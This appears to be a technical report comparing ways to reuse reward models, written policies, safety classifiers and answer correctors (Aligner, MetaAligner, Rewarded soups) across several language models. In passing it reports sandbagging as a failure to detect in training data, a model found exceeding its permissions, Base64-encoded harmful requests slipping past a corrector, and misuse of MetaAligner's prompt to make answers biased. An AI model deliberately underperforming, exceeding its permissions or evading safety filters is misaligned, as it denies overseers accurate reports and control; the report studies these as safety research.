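*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on moving a reward model between models. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Malik and colleagues then checked whether a high benchmark score predicts how useful a reward model is in two different jobs.

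The first job was choosing among finished answers. Tülu 3 8B SFT, a model with supervised fine-tuning only, wrote 16 answers to each question, and each of 113 reward models selected the one it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they selected. A reward model's family didn't seem to matter much here. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did better than all 14 Tülu-based ones that Malik and colleagues also tried in the second job.

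For the second job, training, they used each of 17 reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and averaged its scores on nine tasks. The model's average before PPO was 54.1.

| Reward model built on | Preference data behind it | Benchmark score | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (nine versions) | Tülu, or Tülu and Skywork | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
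| Tülu 3 8B SFT (two versions) | Skywork only | 65.6 and 66.7 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (three versions) | Tülu, or Tülu and Skywork | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and gave the smallest gains of the three groups. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base model, so a shared base wasn't enough. Shared data wasn't enough either, since one Llama-based reward model was trained on exactly the Tülu preference data and still brought the trained model only to 56.4. The remaining three of the 17 reward models were Tülu-based and had very poor benchmark scores. They belonged to a group that Malik and colleagues had deliberately spoiled by training on flipped preferences, yet one of the three also brought the trained model to 56.4.

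They don't fully explain the result, but they found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model or its relatives. A reward model from a different family could therefore score the policy's answers inaccurately. This bias may do little harm when the reward model chooses among 16 answers, but more when thousands of training steps reinforce it.

The evidence covers only one trained model and three reward models from outside its line, and the average over nine tasks doesn't show what happened to safety. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that split text into the same tokens as the trained model, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement with PPO. A reward model for Small can in principle score text from Other, but the company might have to do some engineering first.

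They advise reusing the recipe for a good reward model rather than the finished model. For the company, that would mean keeping Small's preference data and training settings, and building a new reward model from Other before training Other. It could still use the old reward model to choose among several finished answers. This would also work on Rented, but the company would have to generate the extra answers.

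### Written policies

A written policy is the easiest component to reuse across models because it isn't tied to a particular tokenizer or model lineage. But someone has to turn it into training data, a reward or a prompt before it can affect a model.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, describes how to train a model using a short list of principles, called the constitution. The model answers harmful prompts, then criticises and rewrites its answers according to a principle from the list. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers under the same principles, and its choices are used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. The principles replace human judgements about harmlessness, so a developer can produce labels for a new model without hiring people to repeat the comparisons.

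Anthropic has since replaced the short list with a much longer document, its 2026 constitution, which explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. Anthropic says that Claude models use the constitution to write training conversations, produce suitable answers and rank alternatives, all of which can be used to train later Claude models. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but Anthropic says that some models it trains for specialised uses don't fully fit it, so a single policy doesn't work for every model even within one company.

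OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024 to guide researchers and the people who write and rank training answers. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, uses written safety specifications more directly in training. A reasoning model receives the relevant specification with a prompt and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model that also has the specification discards the poor examples. Developers then delete the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using the judge to supply the reward.

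Both methods partly avoid the off-policy problem, since the model in training, or a close relative, writes fresh answers under the policy. But only the text carries over, so for each new model the developer has to generate and filter the data again, repeat the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and test the result. A judge reused from an earlier project may be unreliable on unfamiliar answers, like any other reward model. The survey on reward models treats rubrics and principles as part of the reward function and recommends versioning them with the reward model, because a small change in wording can change what the training rewards.

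Sharing the document doesn't guarantee the same behaviour either. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave models a large number of requests that set one principle against another. Five OpenAI models governed by the same Model Spec often responded differently. Where they disagreed strongly, all five broke the Spec 5 to 13 times as often. The document is probably part of the cause, because it leaves some conflicts unresolved and models from different training runs then resolve them differently. Even after OpenAI had maintained the Model Spec for more than two years, its tests found GPT-6.1 Astra going beyond its permissions.

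### Safety classifiers

Developers can run a safety classifier alongside a model without retraining the model, so classifiers are the clearest example of a component that can serve several models at once. They require extra computation and block some harmless requests.

Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known open example. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 14,000 labelled prompts and answers. The classifier receives a conversation and a list of forbidden categories, and writes either "safe" or "unsafe" with the category violated. Because the list is part of the input, a developer can edit it without retraining, although the classifier is most reliable on categories like those in its training data. Checking both the prompt and the answer takes two extra passes through the classifier. That is a modest amount of extra computation for a 70-billion-parameter model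 like Large, but a substantial amount for Small, which is no bigger than the classifier.

Meta's report on the Llama 3 models found that filtering both prompts and answers in English with Llama Guard 3 removed most of the policy violations that got past Llama 3's own training, but roughly doubled the rate of false refusals. Developers also use the classifier with models from other companies, but the false-refusal figure is specific to its use with Llama 3. Adding a filter would be harder to justify for a model that already refuses too much.

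For Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a constitution that lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content, mainly about chemical weapons. They used a language model to generate a large set of synthetic prompts and answers from it, then trained two classifiers on the set. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the target model writes it and can stop it partway. The permitted content trains the classifiers to allow ordinary chemistry questions. On real traffic to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%. When the policy changes, the developer edits the constitution, generates new data and retrains the classifiers, without changing the target model. Anthropic has since used classifiers of this design to protect several Claude models, beginning with Claude Opus 4. This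 shows that the method has been reused across models, but not necessarily that the same classifier weights have been.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses much less computing. It judges each answer together with its prompt, because some answers look harmless alone. A lightweight first check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The system needs about a fortieth of the computing of a single large classifier that reads every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic. Much of the saving comes from probes on the target model's own activations, which avoid processing the text again with another model. Relying on these probes makes the classifier less portable, though Anthropic can train a new probe for each Claude model with little computing.

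OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025 in versions with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. The developer supplies a written policy at run time along with the content to check, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. The company with five models could use one copy for all of them and switch between the public policy and the schools policy by changing the text. OpenAI uses a similar internal model, Safety Reasoner, across several of its products, so this approach has been documented in use with more than one model.

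However, reasoning takes time and computing. OpenAI says safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some of its launches, and it runs small, fast classifiers first to decide which content needs the slower check. It also says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on difficult risks. A developer with a stable policy and plenty of labels may therefore do better with a conventional classifier. Supplying the policy at run time is most useful when rules change often or examples are scarce.

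A classifier that takes text instructions is also sensitive to their wording. In their forecasting work, Chen and colleagues asked a language model to pick out training examples that might teach bad behaviour. With the original instructions, which mentioned signs such as overconfidence and flattery, the model found only 2% of the examples of sandbagging, in which an assistant deliberately does worse than it can. Neutral wording raised this to 9%, and adding forecasts of which failures the dataset was likely to cause raised it to 21%.

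## Can one small model correct the answers of many others?

A corrector replaces a bad answer with a better one, whereas a safety classifier can block the answer but leaves the user with nothing. The standard example is Aligner, which Ji and colleagues trained once and used unchanged on eleven models. All eleven date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models.

### How Aligner learns to correct

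Suppose someone asks what to put in a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking at night, and the model suggests crushed sleeping tablets. A careful editor would warn that human sleeping tablets can kill a dog, and suggest talking to the neighbour and then complaining to the council. The question x, the original answer y_o and the corrected answer y_c form one training example.

Ji and colleagues assembled about 50,000 of these triples from 27,000 questions. Eight open models from the Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 families wrote the original answers. GPT-4 wrote 43% of the corrections, human annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. The rest were probably original answers that the team kept unchanged because they already met its principles. The team instructed GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat to change as little as possible and to leave harmless answers alone.

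Training has two stages. In the warm-up, the corrector receives a question and an answer and learns to reproduce the answer exactly. It then trains on the real corrections. The warm-up improved the final corrector. The team tried using 2% to 50% of the data for the warm-up but couldn't determine the best amount.

The correction stage is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the original answer added to the input. The loss is

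L(φ) = −E[log μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x)].

The corrector's weights are φ, and μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x) is the probability that the corrector writes the corrected answer y_c given the question x and the original answer y_o. E is the average over the training triples. The corrector writes one token at a time, so the log-probability is a sum over tokens, and training makes each token of the correction more likely given the tokens before it.

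The target model's weights don't appear in this loss, although what the developer wants is for the target and the corrector together to produce good answers. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the target gives answer y. The pair could arrive at y_c by way of any first answer, so its probability of doing so is a sum over all of them:

π′(y_c|x) = Σ_y μ_φ(y_c|y, x) π(y|x) ≥ μ_φ(y_c|y_o, x) π(y_o|x).

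The right-hand side keeps only the route through the stored answer y_o. No term in the sum is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as that one term. Taking negative logarithms gives

−log π′(y_c|x) ≤ −log μ_φ(y_c|y_o, x) − log π(y_o|x).

The last term depends on the target but not on the corrector's parameters φ, so it drops out of the training objective. Averaging what is left gives the loss above. Training therefore needs the text of the stored answer but no access to the model that wrote it.

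The missing term still matters for reuse because it affects how loose the inequality can be. If a new target would write the stored answer with probability e^−300, the inequality allows the pair's loss to exceed the corrector's own loss by as much as 300, which is practically no guarantee. The derivation therefore explains why one corrector can train without any target model, but only experiments can show whether the corrector will work on a target whose answers are unlike the stored ones.

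If Rented answers the dog question by suggesting the sleeping tablets, the company's software sends the question and answer to the corrector, preceded by a fixed instruction to edit them to be more helpful and harmless. The corrector writes a new answer, and the user sees only that. If Rented had suggested talking to the neighbour, a good corrector would return its answer almost word for word.

Many answers fall between these cases. Ji and colleagues found a direction in the 7B corrector's activations that controls how much it changes an answer. Varying how much of this direction they added shifted the output almost linearly from plain copying to heavy rewriting. The corrector's early layers seem to determine how much to change, and the later layers seem to carry out the edit.

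### The test on eleven models

The team trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters, the smallest from Gemma and the other two from Llama 2. They used five test sets. One has emotional conversations that call for empathy, and another asks for summaries of dialogues. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA contain questions likely to draw harmful answers (700 of each), and TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For helpfulness and harmlessness, judges compared the corrected answer with the original, and the score is

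(wins − losses) / (wins + losses + draws).

A score of 20% could mean 60 wins and 40 losses in 100 comparisons. It doesn't mean that the answers became 20% more helpful. The table gives results for the 7B corrector.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 | Alpaca-7B | Vicuna-33B | Llama2-70B-Chat | Average of all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 27.7% | 25.6% | 90.4% | 99.4% | 89.3% | 95.0% | 82.5% |
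| Dialogue summaries | 6.2% | 6.8% | 10.4% | 78.7% | 58.5% | 70.1% | 55.2% |
| BeaverTails, helpful | 18.6% | 9.3% | 58.4% | 34.9% | 51.0% | 5.2% | 27.6% |
| BeaverTails, harmless | 25.8% | 9.3% | 30.3% | 47.0% | 55.9% | 2.4% | 21.2% |
| HarmfulQA, helpful | 16.3% | 8.4% | 69.4% | 38.2% | −1.0% | −6.6% | 16.1% |
| HarmfulQA, harmless | 28.0% | 7.0% | 42.1% | 70.7% | 33.6% | 4.1% | 26.4% |
| TruthfulQA | −1.2% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 11.8% | 3.2% | 9.1% | 4.0% |

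Harmlessness rose for every target model, most of all for those with little safety training, such as Alpaca-7B, whose answers needed far more correction than Llama2-70B-Chat's very few problems. On HarmfulQA, the corrector made Llama2-70B-Chat less helpful by 6.6%, or about 46 more losses than wins in 700 comparisons. Llama2-7B-Chat fell by 5.7% on the same measure. GPT-4 did slightly worse on TruthfulQA with each of the three correctors.

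A bigger corrector helped only a little on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. Averaged over the two datasets, the harmlessness gain was about 22% with the 2B corrector, 24% with the 7B and 26% with the 13B. The helpfulness gains were 18%, 22% and 20%. Size mattered more for the dialogue summaries, where the gains were 36%, 55% and 60%.

The paper reports two very different averages for the 7B corrector's effect on helpfulness, 68.9% in the abstract and 21.9% in the results. Both come from the same set of results. The averages for empathy and dialogue summaries have a mean of 68.9%, and the averages for helpfulness on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA have a mean of 21.9%. The abstract then reports 23.8% for harmlessness, which comes from BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, so it sets gains on different test sets side by side. (The version that Ji and colleagues published at NeurIPS has 22.8% in its abstract and 23.8%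 in its text. The table supports 23.8%.)

For a company that wants safer answers without losing usefulness, 21.9% is the better guide. The empathy scores are also doubtful evidence of general skill, because the team prepared 4,300 training examples from the same collection of emotional conversations and doesn't say whether these correctors were trained on them.

### How far to trust the scores

GPT-4 judged each pair of answers and explained its verdicts, which crowd workers then checked. GPT-4 had also written 43% of the training corrections, so it may have favoured a corrector that had learned to write like it. The crowd workers couldn't fully remove such a bias because they saw GPT-4's reasoning.

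To check GPT-4's judgments, Ji and colleagues ran a double-blind human comparison for the 2B corrector on four targets. The human and GPT-4 judgments mostly agreed. For harmlessness with GPT-4 as the target, for example, the corrector scored 25.4% with human judges and 29.2% with GPT-4 as the judge. This makes a large bias towards GPT-4's own style unlikely, at least for the smallest corrector.

Judges may also have favored longer answers. Correction more than tripled the average length of Claude 2's answers, lengthened GPT-4's by about 60% and shortened Llama2-70B-Chat's by about a quarter. Claude 2 gained the most in helpfulness on the two harmful-question sets, while Llama2-70B-Chat came out slightly negative overall. But length can't explain all the gains, because Alpaca-7B gained more than 30% on both sets while its answers stayed the same length. Adding the 2B corrector to GPT-4 Turbo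 also raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 55.0% to 58.3%.

A longer answer isn't always more useful. In an example from the paper, a user asked GPT-4 for legal brothels in Tokyo that admit foreigners, and GPT-4 refused in one sentence. The 13B corrector rewrote the refusal as a paragraph that still refused, treated such places as illegal although the user had asked for legal ones, and suggested joining a community group.

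Eight of the eleven target models contributed to the corrector's training data, which is the most serious limit on what the results show about reuse. Six of them (Alpaca-7B, the three Vicuna models and the two smaller Llama 2 chat models) wrote original answers, and GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat wrote corrections. Only GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Beaver-7B, a model with safety training, contributed nothing to the data.

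Across BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, the 7B corrector improved harmlessness by an average of about 30% for the six models that supplied answers for its training and 18% for the three that didn't. Without Claude 2, the second average falls to 9%. The corrector may work worse on unfamiliar models, or GPT-3.5 and Beaver-7B may have had fewer harmful answers to fix. Either way, the evidence for transfer to unfamiliar models comes from only three models, and Claude 2 gained far more than the other two.

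### Could the target correct itself?

A target model can also criticise and rewrite its own answer without a corrector. Ji and colleagues compared this self-revision with their 7B corrector on four target models. When GPT-4 revised its own answers, helpfulness rose by 26.6% and harmlessness by 15.3%. With the corrector, the gains were 17.5% and 26.9%. Llama2-13B-Chat, revising its own answers under prompts from Constitutional AI, gained 27.4% in harmlessness, more than the 19.5% gain with the corrector, but became no more helpful. On the weaker Alpaca2-7B and Beaver-7B, the corrector was better on both measures.

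A corrector has the clearest advantage when the model it corrects is poor at judging its own work. For a strong model such as GPT-4, the choice between a corrector and self-revision depended on which criterion mattered more. Current models are probably much better at revising their own answers than GPT-4 was in 2023.

The team also compared correction with training the target model, Alpaca-7B, directly. They fine-tuned it on their own data by three methods and tested each version against the original model with a corrector. On helpfulness, the corrected answers won by 23.1% against supervised fine-tuning, 24.4% against RLHF and 49.1% against DPO. On harmlessness, they won by 21.9% against RLHF and were level with the other two. This is a good result for the corrector, but Alpaca-7B is a weak model, and the outcome may depend on how well the team tuned the other methods.

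Correctors can also damage answers that have nothing to do with safety. But with the 7B corrector, average scores rose by 2.9% on HumanEval, a coding test, and by 1.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The team's explanation is that the corrector inherits general abilities from Llama 2, the model it was built on, and can copy an unfamiliar answer rather than risk changing it.

### Using corrections as training data

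A developer can also run the corrector before deployment and train the target on the corrector's output. The target writes an answer A, the corrector turns it into A*, and the two become a preference pair with A* as the better answer. The developer trains the target on many such pairs, then repeats the process with the improved model.

This partly avoids the problem with borrowed preference data. The rejected answer comes from the model in training, and the preferred answer is an edited version of it, so the pair is likely to be closer to what the model already writes than two answers from another source would be.

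Ji and colleagues ran three rounds of training on Alpaca2-7B, their fine-tuned version of the Llama 2 base model. In the ordinary version, they trained the model with RLHF and with DPO, using a different set of public preference data each round. In the other version, they trained a corrector on each set and used it to make new preference pairs from the model's answers. The ordinary rounds made the model more helpful but left its answers unsafe. With the corrector's pairs, safety improved and helpfulness rose in every round.

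A related experiment went less well. The team had Alpaca-7B answer their training questions, corrected the answers with the 7B corrector, and trained models on the result. Harmlessness improved greatly with every training method. But Alpaca-7B's average helpfulness rose by 14.0% after supervised fine-tuning and fell by 38.9% after RLHF and 51.3% after DPO. The trained models had become cautious and gave less information. Supervised fine-tuning on corrected answers also worked for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Alpaca2 models, raising helpfulness by 28.4% and 8.2%. Both were trained on corrections of Alpaca-7B's answers, so one set of questions and answers served several models.

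It isn't clear why RLHF and DPO preserved helpfulness in the three-round experiment and destroyed it here. The starting models and the correctors' training data both differed. A developer using a corrector this way would do best to start with supervised fine-tuning. Users would then get answers without the delay of a second model, but the company would again need one training run per model, and it couldn't train Rented unless its owner offered fine-tuning.

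### Independent tests

There seems to be no published test of the original correctors on any leading model from 2025 or 2026. The closest thing to a replication is by Azmat and colleagues at IBM, who ran the 7B Aligner on the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Granite-3.3-8B. None of these models contributed to the Aligner's training data, so this is a cleaner test of model transfer.

On each of six test sets, a panel of three language models preferred the corrected answer to the original in 89% to 95% of cases, averaged over the three targets. A panel of reward models preferred it in 73% to 95%. These are plain win rates, so they aren't comparable with the wins-minus-losses scores above. The corrector also reduced harm. On a scale from 0 for completely safe to 1 for maximally harmful, average scores on 313 forbidden requests fell from 0.305 to 0.055 for Llama, from 0.390 to 0.026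 for Mistral and from 0.446 to 0.079 for Granite. It helped less when attackers had encoded the request in Base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits. Llama's score on those requests fell only from 0.171 to 0.129.

These results show that the corrector can work on newer models it has never seen, but base models' answers are easy to improve on. Base models often ramble or simply continue the question, so almost any chat model's reply would be better. A corrector could therefore score well by ignoring the first answer and writing its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model instructed to correct harmful answers, beat Aligner on all six test sets according to the language-model judges, and on five according to the reward models. It is a generation newer than the Llama 2 model Aligner is built on, which may explain its lead. Either way, a developer with a good chat model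 may not need to train a special corrector.

Developers' own post-training also did better than correction for two of the three models. Without a corrector, the chat versions of Llama and Granite scored 0.020 and 0.025 for harm, lower than their corrected base versions. Mistral's chat version scored 0.665, so correction was much safer for that model.

The IBM team also tested Aligner on XSTest, which includes many safe questions that sound dangerous. About half of the answers Aligner substantially changed were already harmless. The published figures imply that it rewrote between 16% and 22% of all harmless answers. Some of those changes may have been improvements, since Aligner's instructions also ask for more helpful answers. But a company using it on a strong model would have a small model rewriting good answers fairly often.

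One remedy is to make the corrector detect harm first. Azmat and colleagues built a 2B corrector that classifies each response as harmful or not and rewrites only those it flags. On XSTest, 91% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The language-model judges also preferred its answers in at least 98% of comparisons. But it left more harm in place than Aligner did, with scores of 0.113 for Llama, 0.142 for Mistral and 0.212 for Granite, because it leaves any answer it fails to flag unchanged. Its high win rate is therefore a poor measure of how safe the whole system is.

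### Later correctors

Later work has changed when the correction happens and what information the corrector gets. *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects one sentence at a time. The target writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the target continues from the corrected text. A harmful opening sentence therefore doesn't lead to a whole harmful answer, and the target can contribute its own knowledge after each fix. However, the method is harder to use with closed models, because the target has to continue from text that another model has edited, and not every API allows this.

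*FactCorrector* (2026) aims only to remove factual errors from long answers. It follows a general scheme in which one model criticizes the answer and another repairs it. The critic reads the question and the answer and returns feedback, either as a score or in words. The repair model then uses the question and the feedback to rewrite the answer. It therefore doesn't have to find the errors itself, but any error the critic misses will probably survive.

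*P-Aligner* (2025) has a similar name but rewrites the user's instruction before it reaches the target model. The paper reports an overall rise in win rate of 28% for GPT-4-turbo and 9% for a version of Gemma 2, with smaller gains on a benchmark whose instructions were already clear and specific. P-Aligner doesn't process the target's answer, so it can't correct mistakes in it.

Waiting until an answer is finished may limit what a corrector can do. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) gave GPT-4o images, questions and the answers from two models that take both images and text, and had it rewrite any unsafe answers. This made both models safer in situations where the image changes what is safe to say. SafeCoDe, the paper's own method, changes token choices during generation. It was more accurate than GPT-4o's corrections and led to fewer refusals,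 but the paper was testing its own method and gave GPT-4o only one attempt at each answer.

The most recent successor to Aligner trades much of Aligner's portability for speed. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) build the corrector into the target model as a set of adapters. After a Granite 3.3 model writes an answer, a router adapter labels it as harmless or as one of six types of harm. If the answer is harmful, a second adapter trained for that type of harm rewrites it. Each adapter affects only the text after a trigger phrase, so the model can reuse the calculations it has stored for the conversation. With ordinary adapters, it would have to process the whole conversation again, once for the router and once for the corrector.

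The router's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.8 on all three test sets. To add a new type of harm, a developer trains one more adapter and retrains the router. But the system can handle only one type of harm per answer, and it loses its speed advantage if the adapters check another model's answers. The company could use the system on a Granite model of its own but not inside Rented.

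Campbell and colleagues also found that ordinary Granite chat models, prompted to correct answers, did about as well as the trained correctors. This agrees with the earlier IBM result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though the two teams overlap and used some of the same datasets. Many of the answers in those datasets came from older models such as Alpaca-7B, so even this 2026 test mainly measured how well a newer model can correct the mistakes of much weaker ones.

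## Can one component serve several criteria?

An Aligner trained for the public policy corrects every answer toward one fixed standard. If the company decides that answers should also be easy for schoolchildren to read, it has to collect new corrections and train again. Most policies include several criteria, so it would help to add or drop one without redoing the rest. A developer can train a single corrector that takes the criteria as text input, or train a small component for each criterion and combine the components with adjustable weights.

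### Naming the criteria in the prompt

Yang and colleagues' corrector, MetaAligner, takes the criteria as text input. Its training data are pairs of answers with a separate preference label for each criterion, so answer A may be better than B on humour and worse on helpfulness. For each pair, an algorithm makes three lists: the criteria on which A is better, those on which B is better, and those on which they are tied. Each non-empty list becomes a training example. For the criteria on which B is better, the corrector receives the question, answer A and an instruction to improve A on those criteria, and it learns to produce B. For the criteria on which A is better, A and B swap roles.

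In one pair from the training data, a user asks which Asian country the assistant likes. In answer A, the assistant would love to visit Kolkata, or maybe Xi'an because it's a cool place. In answer B, it likes Thailand and Japan for their culture and history. Three reward models score the answers as follows.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.12 | 0.37 | B |
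| Harmlessness | 2.15 | 2.17 | B |
| Humour | 0.43 | 0.29 | A |

The pair produces two examples. In the first, the task is to make A more helpful and harmless, and the target output is B. In the second, the task is to make B more humorous, and the target output is A. The answers don't tie on any criterion, so there is no third example. Neither answer is offensive, so the harmlessness gap of 0.02 is probably noise in the reward model, but the algorithm treats it like any other preference.

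The training loss is Aligner's, except that the corrector receives the list of criteria O as well as the question x and the original answer y_o:

L(φ) = −E[log μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x, O)].

The algorithm shuffles the criteria, and the list changes from one example to the next, so the corrector has to read the list.

Training has three stages. In the warm-up, the corrector learns to copy answers, as Aligner does. It then trains on pairs of answers that are equally good on some criteria, learning to replace one with the other when instructed to keep the quality on those criteria the same. The last stage uses the pairs in which one answer is better. When Yang and colleagues left out the middle stage, the 7B corrector's average win rate fell by about 3.5 points on each of two datasets. Leaving out the warm-up lowered it by less than one point.

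To add a criterion after training, the developer writes a one-sentence description of it and puts it in the prompt with the others.

### Results on ten target models

Yang and colleagues trained a separate corrector for each of three datasets, so no single corrector learned more than four criteria. HH-RLHF has everyday conversations, which they scored with reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. UltraFeedback has GPT-4's judgements of instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. For IMHI, psychology experts labelled 7,200 pairs of answers about mental health for correctness, informativeness and professionalism. For each dataset, they trained the corrector in sizes of 1.1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

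The ten target models were three Llama 2 chat models, two Gemma models, three Vicuna models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. For each criterion, GPT-4 compared the target's answer, before and after correction, with a reference answer from the dataset. The gain is the rise in the share of comparisons that the target's answer won.

On UltraFeedback's honesty criterion, the gain averaged 11.5 points with the 1.1B corrector, 34.4 with the 7B and 43.8 with the 13B. But harmlessness on HH-RLHF improved by about 20 points with both the 7B and the 13B. The only loss was a 3.8-point drop in Claude 3 Sonnet's harmlessness win rate with the 1.1B corrector. The UltraFeedback results probably overstate the method's benefit, because GPT-4 supplied the training preferences and also judged the test.

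For comparison, the team trained a 7B Aligner on a single criterion from each dataset and used both it and MetaAligner to correct Llama2-Chat-7B's responses. The uncorrected figures below are MetaAligner's win rates minus the reported gains.

| Criterion | Uncorrected | Aligner | MetaAligner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: helpful (Aligner's training criterion) | 55.0% | 81.9% | 82.0% |
| HH-RLHF: harmless | 52.5% | 72.0% | 77.5% |
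| HH-RLHF: humour | 62.3% | 70.1% | 83.0% |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following (Aligner's training criterion) | 16.7% | 52.4% | 51.3% |
| UltraFeedback: honest | 12.0% | 44.2% | 48.0% |
| UltraFeedback: truthful | 18.7% | 37.2% | 55.7% |
| UltraFeedback: helpful | 16.3% | 39.1% | 44.3% |

MetaAligner averaged 80.83% on HH-RLHF, and Aligner averaged 74.67%. Nearly all of that lead comes from the two criteria that Aligner hadn't trained on. The two correctors scored about the same on the criteria Aligner had trained on, so learning several criteria did little to weaken MetaAligner there. Aligner also improved answers considerably on the criteria it hadn't trained on, presumably because a better answer is usually better in several ways. The test didn't include an Aligner trained on corrections that already take every criterion into account, which would be a more demanding comparison and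 is closer to how Ji and colleagues built theirs.

On UltraFeedback, larger target models gained less than smaller ones within most model families. With the 7B corrector, the average gain over the four criteria was 33.9 points for Llama2-Chat-7B and 26.6 for Llama2-Chat-70B; 38.9 for Gemma-2B and 32.3 for Gemma-7B; and 36.6 for Vicuna-7B and 32.3 for Vicuna-33B. Claude 3 Sonnet gained 21.0. Part of this is a ceiling effect, since stronger models win more comparisons before correction. On HH-RLHF, only the Llama family followed the pattern, and the larger Gemma and Vicuna models gained slightly more than the smallest ones in their families.

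The mental-health dataset includes a test on fine-tuned specialists, which is close to the company's situation with Support. Three of the additional targets were MentaLLaMA models, fine-tuned for this kind of analysis. The two smaller ones gained between 32 and 47 points, but the 33B model gained only 4 to 11. A corrector can evidently improve a specialist's answers. However, the corrector's training data included answers from the 13B MentaLLaMA, and nobody tested whether correction restores safety lost in fine-tuning.

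Llama2-Chat-70B also revised its own answers from the same prompts. Its average win rate on HH-RLHF was 74.1%, compared with 87.6% when the 7B MetaAligner revised the answers. On UltraFeedback, the averages were 57.8% and 63.9%. (The published average for self-revision is 55.05%, but the four underlying scores average 57.8%.) A current chat model can also take a list of criteria as input, so a developer might not need the trained corrector.

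### Criteria the corrector has never seen

Yang and colleagues tested six criteria that weren't in the training data: an answer should be specific, factual, readable, fair (meaning it considers different points of view), free of repetition, and concise. They had Llama2-Chat-70B answer 2,700 UltraFeedback questions and added the six descriptions to the corrector's prompt one at a time, after the four criteria it had been trained on.

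Adding a criterion's description to the prompt raised the 7B corrector's win rate by 25.17 points on "Specific", 14.5 on "Factual" and 17.5 on "Readable", which is good evidence that the corrector was following the description and not just improving answers in general. Size made a large difference on the new criteria. The 1.1B corrector achieved little on most of them, while the 7B averaged a win rate of 48.5% and the 13B averaged 61.25%. Scores were generally higher on the trained criteria than on the new ones. Adding "Fair" improved fairness but made answers less readable and less factual with both larger correctors, perhaps because covering more points of view makes an answer longer and adds claims.

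Four of the six criteria (readability, repetition, length and specificity) are matters of style. A model sees many examples of concise, readable writing in pretraining, so one sentence is enough to tell it what to do. "Factual" is close to honesty and truthfulness, which the corrector had trained on. Only "fair" resembles a contested rule, and it worsened results on the other criteria. These results therefore don't show that the company could paste its schools policy into the prompt.

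A safety policy is harder to serve. The schools policy might allow a pupil to learn how an overdose harms the liver but not how many tablets it takes, with an exception for a pupil who says that a friend has just swallowed some. The corrector would have to find the line and sometimes remove the most informative part of an answer, which none of the six criteria requires. A safety rule would also rarely matter for most UltraFeedback questions, so the average win rate could rise while the few dangerous answers stayed dangerous. To test whether the corrector can follow a safety policy, a developer would need a written policy that it hadn't seen, with test cases on both sides of each line. Classifiers such as gpt-oss-safeguard read whole policies, but they only have to classify content, not correct it.

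Because the criteria are just text, anyone who controls the prompt can describe a harmful criterion. Yang and colleagues warn that people could use MetaAligner this way to make answers more sexist or racist. To prevent this, a company deploying it would have to keep users from editing MetaAligner's prompt.

### One component per criterion

In the other main design, each component learns a single criterion, and the developer decides afterwards how much each should count.

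Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tuned copies of one model separately, each with reinforcement learning on a different reward. They then averaged the weights of the copies:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_Nθ_N, where the λs are not negative and add up to 1.

Here θ₁ to θ_N are the weights of the N fine-tuned copies. A developer who cares more about whether summaries are factual than whether they are complete gives a larger λ to the copy trained for factuality. The result is a single model that runs at the usual speed. The developer can change the balance without further training. The conventional method trains on a weighted sum of the rewards, so it needs a new run for every balance.

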